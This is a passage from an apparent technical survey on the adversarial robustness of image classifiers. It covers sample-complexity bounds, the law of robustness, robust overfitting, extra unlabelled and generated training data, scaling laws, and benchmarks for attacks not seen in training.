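3. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs when q is at least V, far fewer than 2^q for large q. One pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/V)^V) of all subsets.
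4. RERM makes no errors under attack on the examples it trains on. If a classifier is wrong at a perturbed input, its subset must have left out the original example. All subsets that produce the pattern therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^{−q/5} of all subsets do that.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^V .$$

The left side grows exponentially with q, but the right side grows only like a power of q. For V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,609, so 60 failures are impossible. The proof uses the perturbation set only to choose the perturbed inputs at the start and doesn't depend on the set's size or shape, so the bound is the same for tiny changes in brightness and for arbitrary rearrangements of the pixels.

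### Why the √d gap survives

The Gaussian result compares robust and ordinary learning on the same task. The new theorem compares each on its own hardest distribution and shows that both need the same number of examples, up to a constant.

For linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates, that number is of order 10,000/η, or a million for a target error of 1%. The Gaussian task is very far from the hardest. Robustness raises its cost from one example to order √10,000 = 100, which is still far below a million, so both results hold. (Gaussian noise can always produce an example on the wrong side of the boundary, so strictly the bound with η² applies, which is larger still.)

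By contrast, the textbook example of a distribution that is hard for ordinary learning puts most of the probability on a single input and spreads the rest thinly over many others with unrelated labels. The learner has to see most of the rare inputs to know their labels, and this takes so many examples that an attacker can add little to the number needed.

The same reasoning applies to the exponential gap that Dan and colleagues found between robust and ordinary learning for some Gaussian problems. The gap is a ratio of excess errors, and it is large because the excess error of ordinary learning is tiny. The excess robust error in their formula never exceeds the order of d/n.

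Bagging can't close the gap in the Gaussian model either, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm. Only more data or more prior knowledge will help when the data resemble that model. But if RERM fails because each classifier is vulnerable on different inputs, combining classifiers by vote can help without new data. We can't tell which case applies just from a measured gap between training and test robustness, like the one on CIFAR-10.

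### What the bounds leave out

Exact binomial bagging is impossible to run, because even 100 training examples would require about 10³⁰ classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random selection of subsets works nearly as well. Their method takes several votes, each needing a number of runs of order V* plus logarithmic terms. Montasser's algorithm needs order V* + log(1/γ) runs in total. Unlike boosting, both methods can do their runs in parallel.

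Montasser also proved that some classes require at least V* runs of RERM, however much data the learner has. For a class with V = 10, this can mean 2,047 runs. With fewer runs, every learner that can use the class only through RERM will, in some case, have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers achieves the optimal rate. So robustness may require more computation even when it needs no extra data.

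The bounds also require too many examples to be of much use for real datasets. For linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates, the bound of 60V/n guarantees an average robust error of 1% only with at least 60 million examples. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, which is often in the millions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In addition, adversarial training only approximates RERM.

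Neither paper reports experiments with deep networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among networks adversarially trained on random halves of the data would be more robust on new examples, and whether it would reduce robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy during long training.

### When the perturbation set is unknown

All these bounds assume that the learner knows the perturbation set, meaning the changes the attacker may make. Unforeseen attacks violate this assumption. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) works out what a learner can still achieve without it. In one of the paper's settings, the learner never gets a description of the perturbation set but can consult a perfect attacker during training. Given a classifier and an example, the attacker either returns a perturbation that fools the classifier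 or confirms that none exists.

The relevant measure is now the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner in the following game. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, waits for the learner's answer and then reveals the label. The opponent can choose each input and label in response to earlier answers, as long as some classifier in the class fits all the labels so far.

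The Littlestone dimension of a class of 1,024 thresholds is 10, because the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the answer wrong. For thresholds at every point of a line, it is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner with a perfect attacker can robustly learn a class, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The learner therefore cannot learn thresholds on a line in this setting, although 459 examples were enough above.

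Extra unattacked examples can't remove this obstacle, because the proof already gives the learner the exact distribution of unattacked inputs. The perturbation set is one of many, and the learner can identify it only from successful attacks. With 1,024 thresholds, about five attacks must succeed before the learner can be robust. For other classes the proven minimum is much smaller, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether more unattacked data could help there.

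The results are more encouraging for a learner that can keep updating after deployment. If it sees every successful attack, learns the correct label and adjusts its classifier, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which is 10 for the 1,024 thresholds. This holds even if the attacker invents new methods, as long as some classifier in the class withstands all of them.

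A learner that trains against an imperfect attacker such as PGD and then stops gets a much weaker guarantee. Its error is small against the same attacker on new examples, but a stronger attacker may succeed far more often. This guarantee applies to a special learning algorithm, and Montasser and colleagues note that nobody had proved it for standard adversarial training. A learner with perfect attackers can cover several known kinds of attack by using one attacker for each kind.

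To withstand unfamiliar attacks, a learner therefore needs information about those attacks or assumptions about what they can look like. Montasser's bagging result has since lowered the bound on the number of times the learner consults a perfect attacker, from exponential in V and V* to polynomial in both, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

### The law of robustness

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among many classifiers may help because it acts like a larger model. They compare this with the law of robustness, a separate line of theory about how large a model has to be. That theory measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio of the change in a model's output to the L2 size of the change in its input. If K is small, small perturbations can't change the output much.

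Bubeck and Sellke proved the general law in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples with noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has partly memorised the noise. Then, up to logarithms,

$$K\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The law assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means any smooth function is almost constant over most of the distribution. A single function with Lipschitz constant K then matches the noise in n labels with probability at most about e^{−nd/K²}. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², or equivalently, if K is at least about √(nd/p), which is the law's bound.

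A model can often memorise n labels with about n parameters, but to do so smoothly it needs about nd, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 150 million. This figure is crude because photographs effectively vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways and the law omits constants. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a model with enough parameters may still be easy to fool.

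Several papers from 2026 extend the law:

- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved up to a logarithm that two-layer networks with m neurons and a common kind of activation need K of order √(n/m), however large their weights are. For three-layer networks, the law can fail if the weights are unlimited.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxed the assumptions about the data, including the one that the examples are independent.
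- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, which again need order nd parameters to fit the data and remain stable.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to the robust generalisation gap, and *Does Order Matter* takes up this question. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, R the squared loss on the unattacked training data and ε an L2 budget. The paper shows that

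$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+K\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

With or without an attack, the loss on new data can't be lower than the noise variance σ², and an attack can change the output on a training example by at most Kε. If σ² = 0.25, the training loss R = 0.04 and Kε = 0.1, then the training loss under attack is at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09, so the gap between the two losses under attack is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

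The gap this bound guarantees comes entirely from memorised noise, and the bound weakens as the attack gets stronger. The same formula gives 0.21 with no attack and zero at Kε = 0.3, so it doesn't explain why attacks make the gap larger.

The paper then combines the inequality with a version of the law for arbitrary data, proved in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022). For models that fit below the noise level, it again finds that K must be at least of order n^{1/d}. For CIFAR-10, n^{1/d} is about 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the number of images. For models with a small robust loss, the bound on K also depends on the attack budget. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and both apply only to the squared loss, whereas image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy.

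## Experiments that add data

To test whether real image classifiers lack robustness because they lack data, researchers can change the amount of training data and measure robustness again. This is more direct than theory, which can't settle the question. The gap to explain is the one described earlier on CIFAR-10, where Schmidt and colleagues' network resisted attack on almost every training image but only 47% of test images.

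To test how the amount of training data affects robustness, the researchers trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The classes were balanced, and each larger subset contained the previous one. For every subset size and attack budget, they reported the best result among networks of different sizes trained against different budgets, because they were studying the dataset rather than any one network. On all three datasets, networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack.

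Some of that difference is inevitable, since a model's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. SVHN provides better evidence because it has more than 600,000 training images, enough for clean accuracy to level off. Robust accuracy was still rising at that point, as the Gaussian model predicts. Schmidt and colleagues report such levelling off only for SVHN, so the smaller datasets don't test the prediction.

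### Robust overfitting

Part of the CIFAR-10 gap came simply from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. It reached 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. In ordinary training, large networks rarely lose test accuracy this way, so researchers usually train for as long as they can.

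This decline is called robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found it on four datasets. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at its peak and at the end of training. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet) and the L2 budget is about 0.5 (0.3 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | L-infinity, peak | L-infinity, end | L2, peak | L2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
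| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that best resisted attacks on those images. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 53.3% from choosing the version with the test set itself.

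Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises a network when an attack changes its output, had reached 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain PGD training, using the same network design and attack, by stopping it at its best point. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

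Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Penalising large weights, hiding patches of the training images and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 more images, the smaller network's peak accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because accuracy fluctuated by several points late in training and 59.8% was its highest value. Accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five rounds.

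Training for too long therefore lowered the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy by about 8 points, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained. Overfitting may itself result from too little data if it comes from memorising the difficult images, as Lee and colleagues argue.

### Images without labels

The 500,000 extra images came from research on whether the additional data need labels. In 2019, two groups independently proved that they don't in the Gaussian model, and then tried the idea on photographs.

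Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part. Their method, robust self-training, is simple once the images have been chosen:

1. To choose the images, train a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. For each of the ten classes, take the 50,000 pictures that score highest, and leave out any that are close to a test image.
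2. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, without attacks, and use it to label the 500,000 new ones.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with a loss that also penalises vulnerability to attack.

The loss in the last step is that of TRADES:

$$-\log p(y\,|\,x)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big).$$

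Here p(·|x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Only the first term depends on the label y. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an image and 0.6 and 0.4 for its attacked version. The second term is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 before weighting, whichever class is correct.

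The extra images raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images with the ordinary loss and no attacks, clean accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero.

Because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, Carmon and colleagues also tested a certified defence based on randomised smoothing. With a small L-infinity budget of 2/255, the extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

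The benefit of adding more images diminished quickly. The first 100,000 gave about half the gain of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that this trend is hard to measure because the training is difficult to tune. Labels mattered much less than images. With labels for only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, self-training beat a network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images.

On SVHN they could compare guessed labels with real ones, because the dataset comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. The attack budget was 4/255.

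| SVHN training data | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus 531,000 without labels | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

Adding the unlabelled images cut error from 24.7% to 14.0% under attack and from 5.3% to 2.9% without one. Robust accuracy gained over four times as many points as clean accuracy, but clean accuracy had little room to rise. Both errors fell by about the same proportion, so the larger gain in robust accuracy does not clearly confirm the theory.

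The other group, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the value of labels by withholding them from some of the training images. Training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 more images without labels raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. The unlabelled images therefore gave about 94% of the improvement that the labelled ones did (the figure in the abstract is over 95%).

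Even when the first classifier mislabelled 48% of the extra images, the final network was 6.3 points more robust than one trained without them. Uesato and colleagues explain this by splitting robust error into two parts, the images a model misclassifies without an attack and those whose classification an attacker can change. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the first part was about 13% of test images and the second about 41%. Reducing the second part requires keeping the model's answers stable around many images, which can be done without correct labels.

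This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that adversarial training makes a model robust near the images attacked during training. It fits the Gaussian model equally well, because in that model unlabelled examples improve the estimate of the class centres.

### Where the extra images come from

If nearness to the test data matters, images from another source should help less. Uesato and colleagues found that they did when they replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with pictures from the Tiny Images collection. Robust accuracy fell by 5.5 points to 48.6%, still well above the 32.5% reached without extra images.

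Adding more images could also reduce accuracy. Starting from the full CIFAR-10 training set, Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 Tiny Images and reached a robust accuracy of 62.2%. With 500,000, robust accuracy fell to 58.0% and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the decline to a larger share of images that don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues did well with 500,000 images from the same collection, perhaps because their selection method was trained to recognise irrelevant images. Uesato and colleagues instead started from web searches for the class names and ranked the results by the confidence of a ten-class classifier.

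The size of the gain also depends on the attack. The network trained with 200,000 extra images was 5.1 points more robust than a TRADES network of the same design under a 20-step attack, but only 0.8 points more robust under a stronger one. A deeper network, with 106 layers instead of 34, added another 3 points under the stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues tried deeper networks because network size had also become a limit. With this much data, the smaller networks no longer resisted attacks well even on their own training images.

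### Generated images

Web collections contain a limited number of suitable pictures, so researchers turned to image generators, which can produce any number. The most successful are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Sehwag and colleagues used a million generated images per experiment in 2021. By 2023, other groups had used up to 50 million for CIFAR-10, and the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 71.07%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million distinct generated images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

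Generated images can almost replace real ones in adversarial training. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the proportion of generated images in each training run, drawing them from a pool of 50 million. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to compare, and measured its robust accuracy with 40-step PGD.

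| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit, since Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and transformers overfit easily on small datasets. The last two rows are more surprising, because a network that never trained on a real CIFAR-10 photograph was almost exactly as robust on real test photographs as the network trained on the best mixture.

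The generator was itself trained on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its pictures contain no new observations. The improvement must come from how the generator fills in the space between those images, which depends on assumptions built into its design. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that such prior knowledge might substitute for data. The result also means that the 50,000 training images contain enough information to train a much more robust model than direct adversarial training produces.

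### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this approach could go. The formula they fitted, which the discussion of distances between datasets used to compare image sets, adds up three sources of loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

- L is the loss on the CIFAR-10 test set. It combines performance with and without an attack, and lower is better.
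- N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images.
- A and α describe the loss due to the limited size of the network. A sets its scale, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows. (α and β have nothing to do with the contrast and brightness settings of the blind-spot attack.)
- B′ and β do the same for the limited number of images.
- E′ is the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality.

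B′ and E′ depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, F:

$$B'=B\,(1+F)^{v},\qquad E'=E\,(1+F)^{u}.$$

The constants A, B, E, α, β, u and v come from fitting the formula to training runs. The limits of 0.48 and 0.56 quoted earlier are the fitted values of E′ at F = 0 and F = 1.76, and they imply that u is about 0.15.

Under the formula, adding images has diminishing returns. If β were 0.5, quadrupling the number of images would halve the second term, and halving it again would take sixteen times the original number. The other two terms would not change.

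Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. Training a network with N weights on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Under their formula for dividing a fixed number of operations between network size and data, both should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much computation should go into a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images.

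Bartoldson and colleagues followed this advice and trained a network of 79 million weights on more images than the previous record holder had used. It reached 71.59%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and the same amount of computation, had reached 70.69%. They then applied the same advice with more computation, over 10²¹ operations, to train a model that reached 73.71%.

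The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, even if the generated images are perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take some 10³⁰ operations. That is about a billion times as many as their best model needed, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

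The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates to four billion times the computation of the largest run used in the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, in which the loss keeps falling as computation grows, with no floor. For images with F = 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, already below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as the limit. Both curves fit the available runs reasonably well, so those runs can't establish that a ceiling exists, but they do support the weaker claim that each further point of robustness from these methods takes much more computation than the last.

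### When an attack changes the right answer

A ceiling would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. In the test described earlier, people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the 73.71% model. If they labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, so about 10% of the attacked images would no longer match their labels to an average rater.

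The share is lower, about 7% of the test set (727 images), under the stricter rule that Bartoldson and colleagues used to judge images invalid. An image was invalid if at most one of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly and no person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

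The match between this 90% and the scaling law's ceiling is suggestive but may be a coincidence. The attack searched for changes that fool one particular network, and the raters saw only the images that fooled it. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacking a more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images, and an attack aimed directly at people might produce more still. So 90% is an estimate for this set of attacked images, not a limit on what a classifier could achieve.

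Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training create them too. The network then has to learn the label "horse" for a picture that now looks like something else. Adding more images of the same kind would not prevent this.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

In the survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), RobustBench still has the best results. The table lists the most robust model in each category and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on the same dataset.

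| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after training by suppressing small variations in its features. The model that holds the CIFAR-10 record for L-infinity attacks has the same network design as the 73.71% model of Bartoldson and colleagues. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which appeared a month before Bunzel's survey, still ranks their model first.) The latest gain on the leaderboard therefore came from a change to trained networks and not from more data.

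Wu and colleagues came close to the record in 2025, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy, using 50 million generated images instead of 300 million. They trained a large transformer for five times the standard length; a standard run reached 72.17% robust accuracy. The longer run did not suffer from robust overfitting, even though they kept the final version of the network rather than the best one. This is further evidence that the overfitting seen in 2020 came from having too few images for the length of training.

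None of these results tests the predicted ceiling. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 15 points below it, and the scaling law does not cover ImageNet. The results fit the prediction of slow progress, since the CIFAR-10 record rose by less than 2 points after the scaling study. But the newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, so the slowdown may partly reflect fewer entries.

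In 2018, an attack could reduce an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 87% to 47%, a drop of 40 points. For the current record holder, the drop is about 18 points. More data produced much of this improvement, and larger networks, early stopping and better training methods also contributed.

### Data and unfamiliar attacks

These CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments all tested kinds of perturbation that the researchers had prepared for, on standard test images. They show that more data narrows the gap in robustness between training and test images for a known kind of attack. A network trained on 300 million CIFAR-10-style images could still have blind spots in photographs with unusual contrast, because a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 well will rarely produce such images. Most of these networks were also trained only against perturbations within an L-infinity budget.

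The closest evidence on other kinds of changes comes from ordinary models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures with coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and also used artistic renderings of the same classes. Attack success, measured as a share of the images a model had classified correctly, fell by an average of only 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. This figure overstates the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models from another family, trained on about 155 times as much data, had slightly higher rates. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute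 DINOv2's advantage to careful selection of its training images.

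## Experiments with attacks not seen in training

More data makes a network more robust to the kind of attack it trains against, but an attacker can use another kind. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside its perturbation set, so researchers have to test how much protection carries over.

### How little two perturbation sets can share

On CIFAR-10, neither the usual L-infinity set nor the usual L2 set contains the other. On larger photographs, the two sets have almost none of their volume in common, although both contain only changes that are hard to see. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 3, a change drawn at random from the L-infinity set almost certainly has an L2 norm of about 3.5, which is over the L2 budget. A change drawn at random from the L2 set alters most values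 by only 2/255 or so, but its largest alteration is around 9/255, which is over the L-infinity budget.

### Scoring a model on unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far protection carries over. Their paper has two quite different versions, and the first, from 2019, compared 48 adversarially trained models under eight attacks. The models were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design, trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. Three of the attacks used the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The other five were:

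- Elastic, which warps the image smoothly.
- JPEG, which alters the numbers that the JPEG format stores and then decodes them into a picture.
- Fog and Snow, which draw artificial weather over the image.
- Gabor, which adds patches of striped noise.

In each case the attack uses gradients to search for the most harmful version, such as the worst arrangement of snowflakes.

Accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, because a budget for fog and a budget for warping have no common unit. The researchers therefore introduced a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which compares a model with others that trained against the attack in question. For a model M and an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, it is

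$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the accuracy achieved by adversarial training against A at the same attack size. According to OpenAI's research summary *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence built with prior knowledge of the attack.

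For elastic warping, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. Suppose a model trained differently has accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 25, 10 and 5 at the same sizes. These add up to 240, so its score is 100 × 240/402.3, or about 60.

The researchers then averaged the scores for the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2. For models trained on L-infinity or L2 attacks, all six are held-out attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 20.1 against L1, 24.9 against Elastic, 1.8 against JPEG, 15.8 against Fog, 11.9 against Snow and 4.9 against Gabor, for an average of 13.2.

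### Stronger training, weaker transfer

The table shows how this average changes with the training budget.

| Training attack and budget | Score against L-infinity | Average over six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600/255 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200/255 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
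| L2, 2,400/255 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800/255 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks not seen in training, since every average is far above 13.2. But when the L-infinity budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L-infinity attacks rose by 17 points while the held-out average fell by almost 5. Someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have concluded that the model had become more robust.

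A loss of clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two norms. The L-infinity model with a budget of 16/255 classified 74.5% of unattacked images correctly and the L2 model with a budget of 2,400/255 classified 76.8%, yet their averages on held-out attacks differ by 13 points. The researchers suggest that training with large L-infinity budgets fits the model too closely to that kind of distortion.

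The L2 model's training budget partly explains its good score against L-infinity attacks. The budget is about 9.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and every change within an L-infinity budget of 6/255 fits inside it. The model had therefore trained on a set that contains the smaller L-infinity attacks, but that set does not contain the warping or snow attacks.

Training on larger elastic warping attacks can also reduce robustness to L-infinity attacks. As the training budget for warping rose from 2 to 8, the score against warping rose from 68 to 91, but the score against L-infinity attacks fell from 37 to 31. OpenAI similarly reports that a little L-infinity training improved robustness to both L-infinity and L1 attacks, but more training then reduced robustness to L1. It also warns that testing too narrow a range of attack sizes can lead to the opposite conclusion.

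### A larger set of attacks

In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues largely rewrote the paper and built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, with 19 attacks that don't use a norm on pixel values, 18 of them new. They dropped the comparison with specially trained models and instead scored each model by its plain average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium strength. Four of these, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, have counterparts in the 2019 set. The others overlay wood-like rings (Wood) or coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), shift colours within horizontal bars (Glitch), or make the image blocky (Pixel).

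In each attack, a fixed procedure generates the distortion from a list of hidden numbers, and PGD adjusts those numbers within a set limit. In the Wood attack, for instance, these numbers are inputs to the sine waves that form the rings.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, taken from the published results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average of eight attacks | JPEG | Lowest of eight |
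|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because the L2 model averages 13.9% over the eight attacks and the L-infinity model 10.0%. This advice looks fragile, since the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%. The 2019 result rests on different attacks and more budgets, so it may still hold, but an average over a few attacks depends a lot on which ones are included.

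An average can also hide near-complete failures on individual attacks. Kaleidoscope alone reduces the L2 model's accuracy to 0.3%, so an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks would reduce it at least that far.

DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of images without attacks, has the best average, but that average may overstate its robustness. PGD left it with 16.7% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, and an attack that hardly improves when its budget quadruples is probably failing for technical reasons. Two attacks from AutoAttack together reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. Since the benchmark's own attacks also rely on PGD, stronger attacks might lower DINOv2's average too.

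The ranking changed when the hidden numbers behind each distortion were random rather than optimised. The ordinary ResNet-50 then averaged 55.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one only 43.2%. Adversarial training therefore helped when an attacker optimised distortions such as snow, but lowered accuracy when they were random. This agrees with the earlier finding that it made CIFAR-10 classifiers worse in severe fog.

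The benchmark also tests more directly whether extra data helps with unforeseen attacks. On a CIFAR-10 version, networks trained on the original images averaged 45.8% with L2 training and 41.5% with L-infinity training. With 50 million generated images, the figures were 51.2% and 51.5%. The networks trained with generated images had smaller training budgets, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training images with patterned pictures such as fractals, helped about as much when added to adversarial training. It raised the average for L-infinity training at 8/255 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. On its own, PixMix averaged 15.0%.

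### Training on several attacks at once

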